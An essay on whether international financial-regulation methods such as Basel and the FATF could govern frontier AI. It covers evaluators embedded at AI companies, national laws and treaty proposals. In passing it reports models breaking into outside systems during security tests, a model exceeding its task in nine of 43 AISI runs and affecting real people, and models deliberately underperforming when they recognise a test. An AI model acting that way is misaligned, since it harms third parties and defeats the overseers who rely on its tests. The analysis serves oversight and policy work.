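| Hiroshima code | The G7, with reports from volunteer companies | No | Companies' own answers | No penalty |
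| AI summits | A different group each time | It signed in 2023 and 2025, but not the ministers' statement in 2024 | Declarations | No penalty |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, and all UN members in the dialogue | Yes | Summaries of research and discussions | Neither creates duties |

Organizers of the international AI summits have struggled to keep the main powers in agreement. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, both China and the United States signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the next summit in February 2026.

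The UN General Assembly created its panel and dialogue in August 2025. They include China, as well as the many countries with no large AI developer, which had no say in the company commitments. The panel's task is to summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Its work may help governments agree about the danger, as the Basel negotiators also needed to, but governments would still have to choose every standard themselves.

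### Adoption by the largest jurisdictions

The American federal government chose self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the pact calls for outside evaluators and mentions possible "laws or regulations" later. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

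California went further in a law that took effect in January 2026. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York passed a similar law, due to apply from January 2027, that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

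California's law therefore holds companies to commitments they write themselves. A similar banking law would let each bank choose its own minimum capital ratio, publish it, and pay a fine for falling below it. Disclosure would still help, because depositors could compare the ratios. But the law also gives companies some reason to promise less, because a cautious developer that publishes a strict framework risks more violations than a careless one that publishes a vague framework.

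The EU has the strongest law on frontier models. Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with companies and others. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, but companies that don't sign must still obey the law.

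In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, which gives the Commission something like a host supervisor's power over market access. The law does not specify what level of risk is unacceptable, so applying the standard still requires judgement.

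Britain has good testers, but AISI relies on developers' agreement to examine their models. Parliament has even less access. After a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted version of METR's report on AI research at Anthropic, White replied on 4 December 2026 that the company could not provide it because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

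Chinese law, unlike American law, requires a company to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. China's tests are more exact than most Western ones. Under a 2024 document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer.

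These percentages are frontier AI's closest equivalent to the 8% capital ratio, but a precise number is not enough. The tests mainly concern illegal or politically unacceptable content, discrimination and inaccurate answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

China's rules may soon broaden, because in November 2026 the government announced plans for AI legislation and for safety standards that cover the whole life cycle of AI systems. These standards could apply to a model during training, before any public service exists. But China has not yet written the legislation or the standards, so other governments cannot compare their own rules with them.

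### Outside assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, citing the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. Both companies then signed agreements with outside groups, on quite different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
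|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information |
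| Further limit | The company cannot veto publication | Findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's terms are more generous. The company writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets METR see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic can redact material such as customers' data, privileged legal advice and details of how it designs its models, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR takes no payment for the work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

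Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz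 (2026) says Goodfire's role seems a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that none of this amounts to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they can see more than the agreement lists, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

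The limits may already matter. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion. An inconclusive report is still useful if it explains what the assessors could not see, and Apollo has the right to explain this.

METR is least like a bank examiner in its authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke every power it gives METR, that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. The first objection is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they can have dangerous practices stopped.

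The same difference makes redactions more damaging in AI. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but they work for an authority that can act on those findings. METR's only power is to publish, and Anthropic weakens that power when it redacts evidence, even if every redaction has a good reason. Transluce has a partial remedy, since the independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings, but that committee belongs to the organisation being assessed.

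Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled what assessors should see, how they should report it or who should pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A firm that hopes for more contracts has a reason to assess its client leniently. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group for outside evaluators, has published a standard on the minimum conditions for their work, and Transluce will use it to document its own work.

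AI assessors also lack a common standard. Unlike bank examiners, who can compare a loan file with a rule, they often have to work out what the rule should be. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature while companies do not make standardised claims about risk and researchers have no settled way to measure loss of control.

### Counterparts in the financial system

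Some parts of the financial system have a rough equivalent in frontier AI, but most of those that spread standards between countries do not.

| In finance | In frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A committee of regulators agrees a common text | The network of institutes works towards common tests, not common limits |
| An 8% capital ratio | Compute thresholds are as exact but decide only which models a law covers |
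| A supervisor can punish a firm | The EU and China have this power, and California can seek fines |
| A host supervisor can refuse entry | The European Commission can restrict a model |
| Examiners work inside banks | Assessors work inside two companies, by invitation |
| Officials review other countries' rules | None |
| The IMF and World Bank assess national supervision, and the IMF attaches conditions to loans | None |
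| The FATF lists countries with weak controls | None |
| A regulator must sign an agreement to keep its vote | None |

Private evaluators have begun to compare companies, though not countries. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a single assessment of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies would act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but no Chinese developer did. Each participant gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

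## Whether the same mechanisms could work for frontier AI

METR can assess the companies that give it access, but nobody yet assesses how well a country supervises its AI developers. Several writers have proposed international arrangements to do this, which draw heavily on those used in finance.

### Four proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan, an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions instead of companies. Its assessors would check whether a jurisdiction had written the international standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them, much as the FATF rates both laws and results. The law might require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre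 could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company. A country too small to have its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

If a jurisdiction failed certification, certified ones would ban products whose supply chains contain its AI, and could refuse to sell it chips. Aviation already works this way, since the American regulator can keep out a country's airlines if its government does not meet international standards for safety oversight. Trager and colleagues also suggest making the bans a condition of certification. A government would then have to punish rule-breakers to keep its own certificate, whereas doing so normally takes a special political effort. They concede that if one key market left, others might follow in a cascade.

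*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser Advanced AI Governance Organization. It would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could mean self-reporting, country reviews like the FATF's, or inspections of large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect governments to find it harder to agree on more intrusive methods.

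Wagman (2026) also argues for copying the FATF in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, drawing on experience as chair of the FATF's risk group and head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Wagman would start with broad norms about dangers that already worry everyone, then turn them into criteria for results rather than technical rules, which would be obsolete within months. Independent panels would judge companies and governments, and those that fell short would lose trust, cooperation and market access. Wagman does not list the criteria, which are the hardest part of the design.

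Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from Basel III instead. Macro-prudential regulation deals with risks that build up across a whole industry, such as a trick for bypassing safeguards that works on several companies' models at once. Mehta's plan covers the models that companies use internally. They would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to specialist groups with plans ready. They would also need stronger safeguards for riskier models, as banks need more capital for riskier loans. One of Mehta's measures of risk is

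effective compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.5, scores 10²⁶ × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 × 10²⁵. A higher score would bring more outside testing, tighter isolation or slower deployment. Requirements would also rise when capabilities grew quickly across the industry.

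| | What it takes from finance | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | FATF reviews of laws and results, with conditional market access | Bans on AI products and chips |
| Ho and colleagues | FATF standards, help with implementation and possibly monitoring | Possible loss of access to AI, computing power or markets |
| Wagman | FATF norms, expert review and a broad coalition | Rising costs, including lost market access |
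| Mehta | Basel risk weights, buffers, disclosure and output floor | Tighter controls on the model, voluntary at first |

Mehta relies less on exclusion than the others do but makes the same general argument. States with large markets agree on a minimum standard, assessors check who meets it, and members withhold something valuable from those who do not. This arrangement protects people only if someone finds breaches before they cause harm and governments can quickly correct a bad standard.

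### Agreement among the main powers

Three financial centres were enough for the Basel Accord, and frontier AI is also concentrated in a few jurisdictions. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and Ho and colleagues note that a few countries host the cloud-computing industry and the supply chain for advanced chips. The EU has customers those developers want. Mehta thinks that agreement among the United States, the EU and a third large jurisdiction would do much to stop companies from seeking out places with lax rules. Trager and colleagues would also let a small group of members start and add others later.

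The United States may even have a domestic reason to want a common rule. In the 1980s American banks did not want to face stricter capital requirements than their Japanese rivals. American developers now face safety laws in California and New York, and might prefer their foreign rivals to face similar ones. But they could also lobby to weaken the state laws, and the federal government has so far chosen a voluntary pact. Congress has not given any agency an instruction like the one it gave the Federal Reserve in 1983.

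The choice of partners is a bigger difficulty. The Federal Reserve's first two partners, Britain and Japan, were American allies. In AI the main rival is China, and the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips. Trager and colleagues accept that the interests of the permanent members of the UN Security Council diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear power.

The United States and its allies could go ahead without China. Ho and colleagues point out that a group like this makes decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Smaller countries adopted Basel rules they had not written because their banks wanted to operate abroad. China's developers have a very large market at home, so they have much less need to operate abroad. Wagman therefore calls an understanding between the United States and China essential, but not sufficient without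 a wider group such as the G20.

An agreement among Western governments looks feasible if the US government decides it wants one. China's participation would depend much more on what the standard required it to give up.

### Measuring compliance

METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good test of what outsiders can measure, because few developers have allowed as much scrutiny. In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that, as of mid-July, the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the limits on what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods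 would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A finding of this kind soon goes out of date. If a model is safe only because it is not capable enough to do much damage, the finding does not carry over to its successor, which may be more capable. A bank with plenty of capital this year, by contrast, can usually absorb a loss next year.

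Secrecy makes the results harder to use abroad. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but a Chinese regulator would have to take them on trust, as would an American regulator reading a similarly redacted review of a Chinese company.

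The tests are also unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes in the wording of a question can significantly change a model's score, and that Britain's AISI does not believe current evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably no help to someone making a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them may not be much help either. Tests are therefore better for clearing weak models than for judging strong ones. Tests can also become too easy as models improve. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to the company's best task-based tests for automated research, which could no longer distinguish one model from the next.

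Mehta adds that some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, a problem that bank examiners do not have when they review mortgages.

On the other side, a standard need not measure danger directly. It could require certain tests, by people with a certain level of access, and an assessor could check whether a company had done them. Mehta proposes counting the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave:

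weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Suppose a company's own team spends 1,000 hours with full access to a model, and Mehta's method gives the team an independence weight of 0.3. Outside experts with an independence weight of 1 also spend 1,000 hours, but they have only an ordinary customer's access, which Mehta suggests weighting at 0.2. The company's team contributes 300 weighted hours and the outside experts contribute 200. With full access, the outside experts would contribute 1,000, so the company has a reason to give it to them.

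Companies could manipulate such figures much as banks manipulated risk weights. In the earlier example, rating the model's autonomy at 0.5 instead of 0.8 would cut its score from 4 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ without making it safer. Mehta's remedy, which resembles the Basel output floor, is a standard table that would limit how far a company could lower its own score. The company would publish both its own score and the one based on the table. Comparing the two would show whether a company had chosen convenient ratings, but it wouldn't reveal a mistake in the table itself.

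Outside review can still improve a company's work before anyone has a precise measure of risk. METR (2026) found that a February report from Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then expected the company to revise the public version. Basel reviewers often prompt similar revisions by sending a regulator a list of faults. METR's joint assessment of four American companies suggests that rivals can accept the same outside assessor.

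Assessors can therefore check whether a developer ran the required tests and whether its argument is coherent. They cannot yet measure a model's safety nearly as precisely as a capital ratio measures a bank's soundness, though that ratio is also imperfect. If a government passed such a review, foreign governments could reasonably treat the grade as evidence of good procedures, but not of safe models.

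### Chips, cloud services and customers

Members of an AI agreement would control several things that outsiders want. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales to China of advanced chips or the machines that make them. Cloud companies can refuse customers, and the European Commission can restrict a model in a market that most developers want to serve. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, suggests that members might limit risky countries' access to advanced AI or cloud services, but only after the Group of Seven had agreed on much more of its AI and data-protection policy.

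Open-weight models weaken this threat because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, whatever a certification body decides. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, trail the leading closed models by some months.

An excluded country therefore loses only the difference between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. Suppose a software company produces 100 units of work without AI, 140 with an open-weight model and 150 with a closed one. If no open-weight model existed, exclusion would cut its output from 150 to 100, a loss of a third. With the open-weight model, output falls only to 140, a loss of under 7%. The loss would be larger for tasks that only the newest models can do, and being months behind may matter a great deal in cybersecurity.

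Releasing a model's weights can also put dangerous abilities entirely outside the agreement's control. A developer can remove material on cyberattacks from the training data, but the new model may still be better at hacking than the last one because it is better at programming.

Downloaded weights are of limited use without chips to run them. A country that wants millions of people to use a model, or thousands of copies to work together, needs large data centres, so restrictions on chips would still constrain it after restrictions on models had failed. Chip restrictions become less effective as computing becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $56 million in six months and $10 million in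 two years.

Import bans would be difficult to enforce too. Regulators can see which country an airline's aircraft come from, but they cannot tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified model helped write its software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that governments find software harder to control than physical goods and would need new methods to trace it.

The incentive also fails if members withhold chips whatever the outsider does. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying restricted technology but not sufficient, because export controls also serve other purposes. If the United States would deny China advanced chips even after China had met every safety standard, the offer of access gives China no reason to meet them. Switzerland faced a milder version of this problem when the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse.

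Private banks choose to avoid countries that the FATF lists, which is help an AI body would lack. Mehta observes that no market continuously reprices an AI developer's risk the way lenders reprice a bank's. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner explains that the FATF has still had more trouble than the Basel Committee getting countries to comply, partly because money laundering happens in far more places than large-scale international banking does. The newest closed models are concentrated in a few places, as international banking was in 1988, but open-weight models are more like money laundering because even one country that still permits them can supply everyone else.

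Exclusion would probably work best on companies that want to sell in rich markets or need vast numbers of foreign chips. It would have much less effect on a country content with models a few months old.

### Finding a breach in time

Bank supervisors can act slowly because breaking a capital rule does not in itself hurt anyone. A bank with a capital ratio of 6% may operate for years, and its supervisor may restore its capital before a crisis comes. If that fails, a central bank can lend money while governments deal with the losses. Mehta notes that AI has no equivalent of this lender of last resort. A company that releases the weights of a dangerous model does the damage as soon as it breaks the rule.

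A breach that begins at a random time between regularly spaced reviews will continue, on average, for half the interval before the next review starts. The last column applies the estimated tenfold fall in training costs every two years.

| Time between reviews | Average wait for the next review | Fall in the cost of training an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Six years (planned FATF cycle) | Three years | 32-fold |
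| Five years (FSAP for the largest financial systems) | Two and a half years | 18-fold |
| One year | Six months | 1.8-fold |
| One month | About two weeks | Under 5% |

The review also takes time. An RCAP assessment lasts about a year, and that cost would fall roughly threefold over the same period. By the time the report came out, many more companies could afford to train models like the ones the assessors began with. Even METR, which has no committee of governments to satisfy, published its two reviews 14 and 16 weeks after the July date they covered.

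Anthropic's record shows that a fault can stay hidden for months in a company that is looking for it. The commentary on its August risk report describes an eleven-month gap in a program that screens for chemical and biological dangers, which the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests that an evaluation partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth, from January, only in August.

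Anthropic found the set of transcripts containing that fourth case while gathering material for METR, which suggests that outside review can help even before it begins. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious. No bank examiner could read a bank's records on that scale. Automated review could therefore partly offset the speed of AI, although a government would want to know why it should trust a company's model to report on the company's models.

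Testing can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when Britain's AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to find hidden data in a simulated network, the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice. Its researchers caught the behaviour and published a report, but only after others had been affected.

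Some breaches are easier to detect than others. A very large training run needs a data centre full of chips, and Ho and colleagues think inspectors could track such projects. But inspectors could not tell from outside whether the developer had skipped a safety test. For this reason, Dario Amodei, in an essay quoted by Gyges, called permanent outside evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of any agreement to slow development.

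Periodic peer review would therefore come too late for the worst dangers. An AI standard would need to require checks before a company released a model or used its most capable models internally, with evaluators present throughout. Countries could still review one another's regulators every year or two, but mainly to confirm that these checks were happening.

### Correcting the standard

Soft law should help here, because amendments need no new treaty. The Basel Committee tightened its trading rules within months of the 2008 crisis. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to meet at least once a year to revise a limit on computing power. Mehta proposes an annual review, with an emergency procedure for new dangers. Wagman prefers to judge results, which would also reduce the need for revisions, since a rule against helping terrorists make weapons can stay the same while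 the tests for it change.

The usual pace of Basel reform is much less encouraging. The Committee's response to the faults in banks' internal models was due nine and a half years after it measured them. If the computation needed for a given ability fell tenfold every two years, it would fall about 56,000-fold in that time. A limit set at 10²⁵ operations would have to come down to about 1.8 × 10²⁰ to catch models of the same ability. The trend may not last that long, but a rule written for one generation of models would be useless well before then.

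The proposals have become dated. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example threshold for frontier models. A model with 20 billion parameters reaches it after training on about 8.3 trillion tokens, and in 2026 that is a fairly small model. Regulators using that threshold would have to either examine many harmless models or raise it, even as better methods made smaller models more dangerous.

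Companies revise their own policies much faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went from version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, to version 3.3, effective 26 May, according to Mehta's references. But a quick procedure lets a company drop inconvenient rules as easily as it fixes bad ones. Mehta says that version 3.0 replaced earlier commitments to pause or halt development with roadmaps and risk reports.

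An international body could let experts adjust the tests and numerical thresholds within limits that governments had agreed. Ho and colleagues suggest something similar when they recommend partnerships with faster expert bodies. But this arrangement would reduce accountability. Skinner argues that the stricter a soft-law standard is, the more likely people are to question its legitimacy, because the regulators who wrote it do not answer to legislatures. Washington and Beijing also seem unlikely to let a committee quickly tighten a limit on their leading companies.

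An international body could probably correct test questions and technical thresholds quickly enough if governments delegated that work to it in advance. A disagreement about how much danger to accept would go back to the governments and could take as long to resolve as it does in Basel.

### Military advantage

The most serious reason to doubt the comparison is that AI has military uses and bank capital does not. A country whose banks lose business to foreign rivals can win it back later, but a country that falls behind in AI may fear that it will never catch up, and that its rival will be able to break into its networks, design better weapons or direct forces more quickly. Governments argued for years over a fifth of a percentage point on bank loans, and they are unlikely to be more willing to compromise on AI.

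Trager and colleagues try to avoid the problem by excluding AI built under the direct authority of the state for military or intelligence purposes. This makes agreement easier, but civilian and military AI are difficult to separate. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's, so slowing civilian developers also slows the armed forces that might use their models. A government could also escape the standard by taking over a civilian project.

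Inspections also raise the fear that rivals will learn technical secrets. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have done this through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expect some states to stay out of the most demanding agreements because others might cheat secretly. They point to the difficult negotiations over checking compliance with the ban on chemical weapons, and to the failure to agree on a system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

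Wagman considers nuclear arms control the wrong model because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure, while states ran the nuclear programmes. This is a good argument for using financial regulators' methods on companies, but it does not make AI less useful to an army. The FATF's experience is a warning, since its standards also cover the financing of weapons of mass destruction, and Iran and North Korea are still on its black list after years of pressure.

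Rival governments have some reason to cooperate on frontier AI because some accidents would hurt all of them. Generals don't benefit from a model they can't control, and neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have a biological weapon. Trager and colleagues similarly argue that the permanent members of the Security Council share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous technology away from smaller groups. Nuclear rivals cooperated to stop other countries from getting the bomb while they continued to build their own.

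Chinese officials have described the danger in similar terms. In September 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

The warning does not bind China, and central bankers also made a worthless declaration about capital in 1982. Still, the committee that issued the warning also wrote the tests for China's generative AI services, so its warning is more likely to influence Chinese rules than a speech at a foreign summit. But fear of very powerful AI could also have the opposite effect, by convincing a government that it must build such AI first.

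The military objection seems close to decisive against any standard that would hold one power back while its rival caught up. It is weaker against a narrow standard on loss of control, AI help with biological weapons and the theft of model weights, because a government has its own reasons to want protection from these, even if it distrusts the other signatories.

### A common testing standard for three powers

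Suppose the United States, the EU and China consider a narrow rule that a developer must run an agreed set of tests before using a powerful model, and must wait if the model fails. Each jurisdiction that complies makes all three safer, which adds 2 to every jurisdiction's score, but delays and lost business subtract 3 from its own. If all three comply, each scores 6 − 3 = 3. A jurisdiction that stays out while the other two comply scores 4, so without a penalty the agreement fails.

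Suppose each complying jurisdiction closes its market to outsiders, and each closure lowers an outsider's score by 1.5. A jurisdiction that stays out while the other two comply now scores 4 − 3 = 1, and does better by joining. Two jurisdictions have to start together, because one that complies alone scores 2 − 3 = −1. The numbers are invented, but with them we can change one condition and hold the rest fixed. In each row of the table, the other two jurisdictions comply.

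| What changes | Score if it complies | Score if it does not | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | Comply |
| Open-weight models cut the loss from each closed market to 0.4 | 3 | 3.2 | Stay out |
| It can cheat in secret, with a one-in-four chance of being caught | 3 | 3.25 | Cheat |
| Staying out brings a military lead worth 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | Stay out |
| Fear of accidents makes each jurisdiction's compliance worth 3.5 to all | 7.5 | 4 | Comply |
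| The tests go out of date, and each jurisdiction's compliance is worth only 1 | 0 | −1 | Comply |

Open-weight models would probably affect China's choice most, because its companies make the best ones. If China stayed out, the United States and the EU would still score 1 each, and either would score only 0.5 by leaving, so a Western agreement could survive, though with less benefit. To deter cheating, inspectors would need a better than one-in-three chance of catching it. They might have that chance with a huge training run, but perhaps not with a skipped test.

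Fear of accidents changes the result more than any penalty in the table. If it raises the value of compliance to 3.5, a jurisdiction gains by complying even if no other jurisdiction does and nobody closes a market. A military lead would then have to be worth more than 3.5 to make leaving the full agreement worthwhile, compared with 2 in the starting case. Shared evidence about accidents may therefore help sustain an agreement more than threats over chips.

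The outdated tests produce a different kind of failure, in which all three keep complying to preserve their access to foreign markets, although they would be just as well off with no standard. If the tests became even worse and compliance were worth only 0.5, the penalties that spread a good standard would hold a harmful one in place, because each would score −1.5 by complying and −2 by leaving while the others stayed.

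Finally, suppose the standard is sound but the United States refuses to join. The EU and China would score 1 each by complying together, and either would score 0.5 by leaving. If complying also made each of them lose more than 0.5 in business to American developers, both would prefer to wait for the United States, as the EU did with its market-risk rules.
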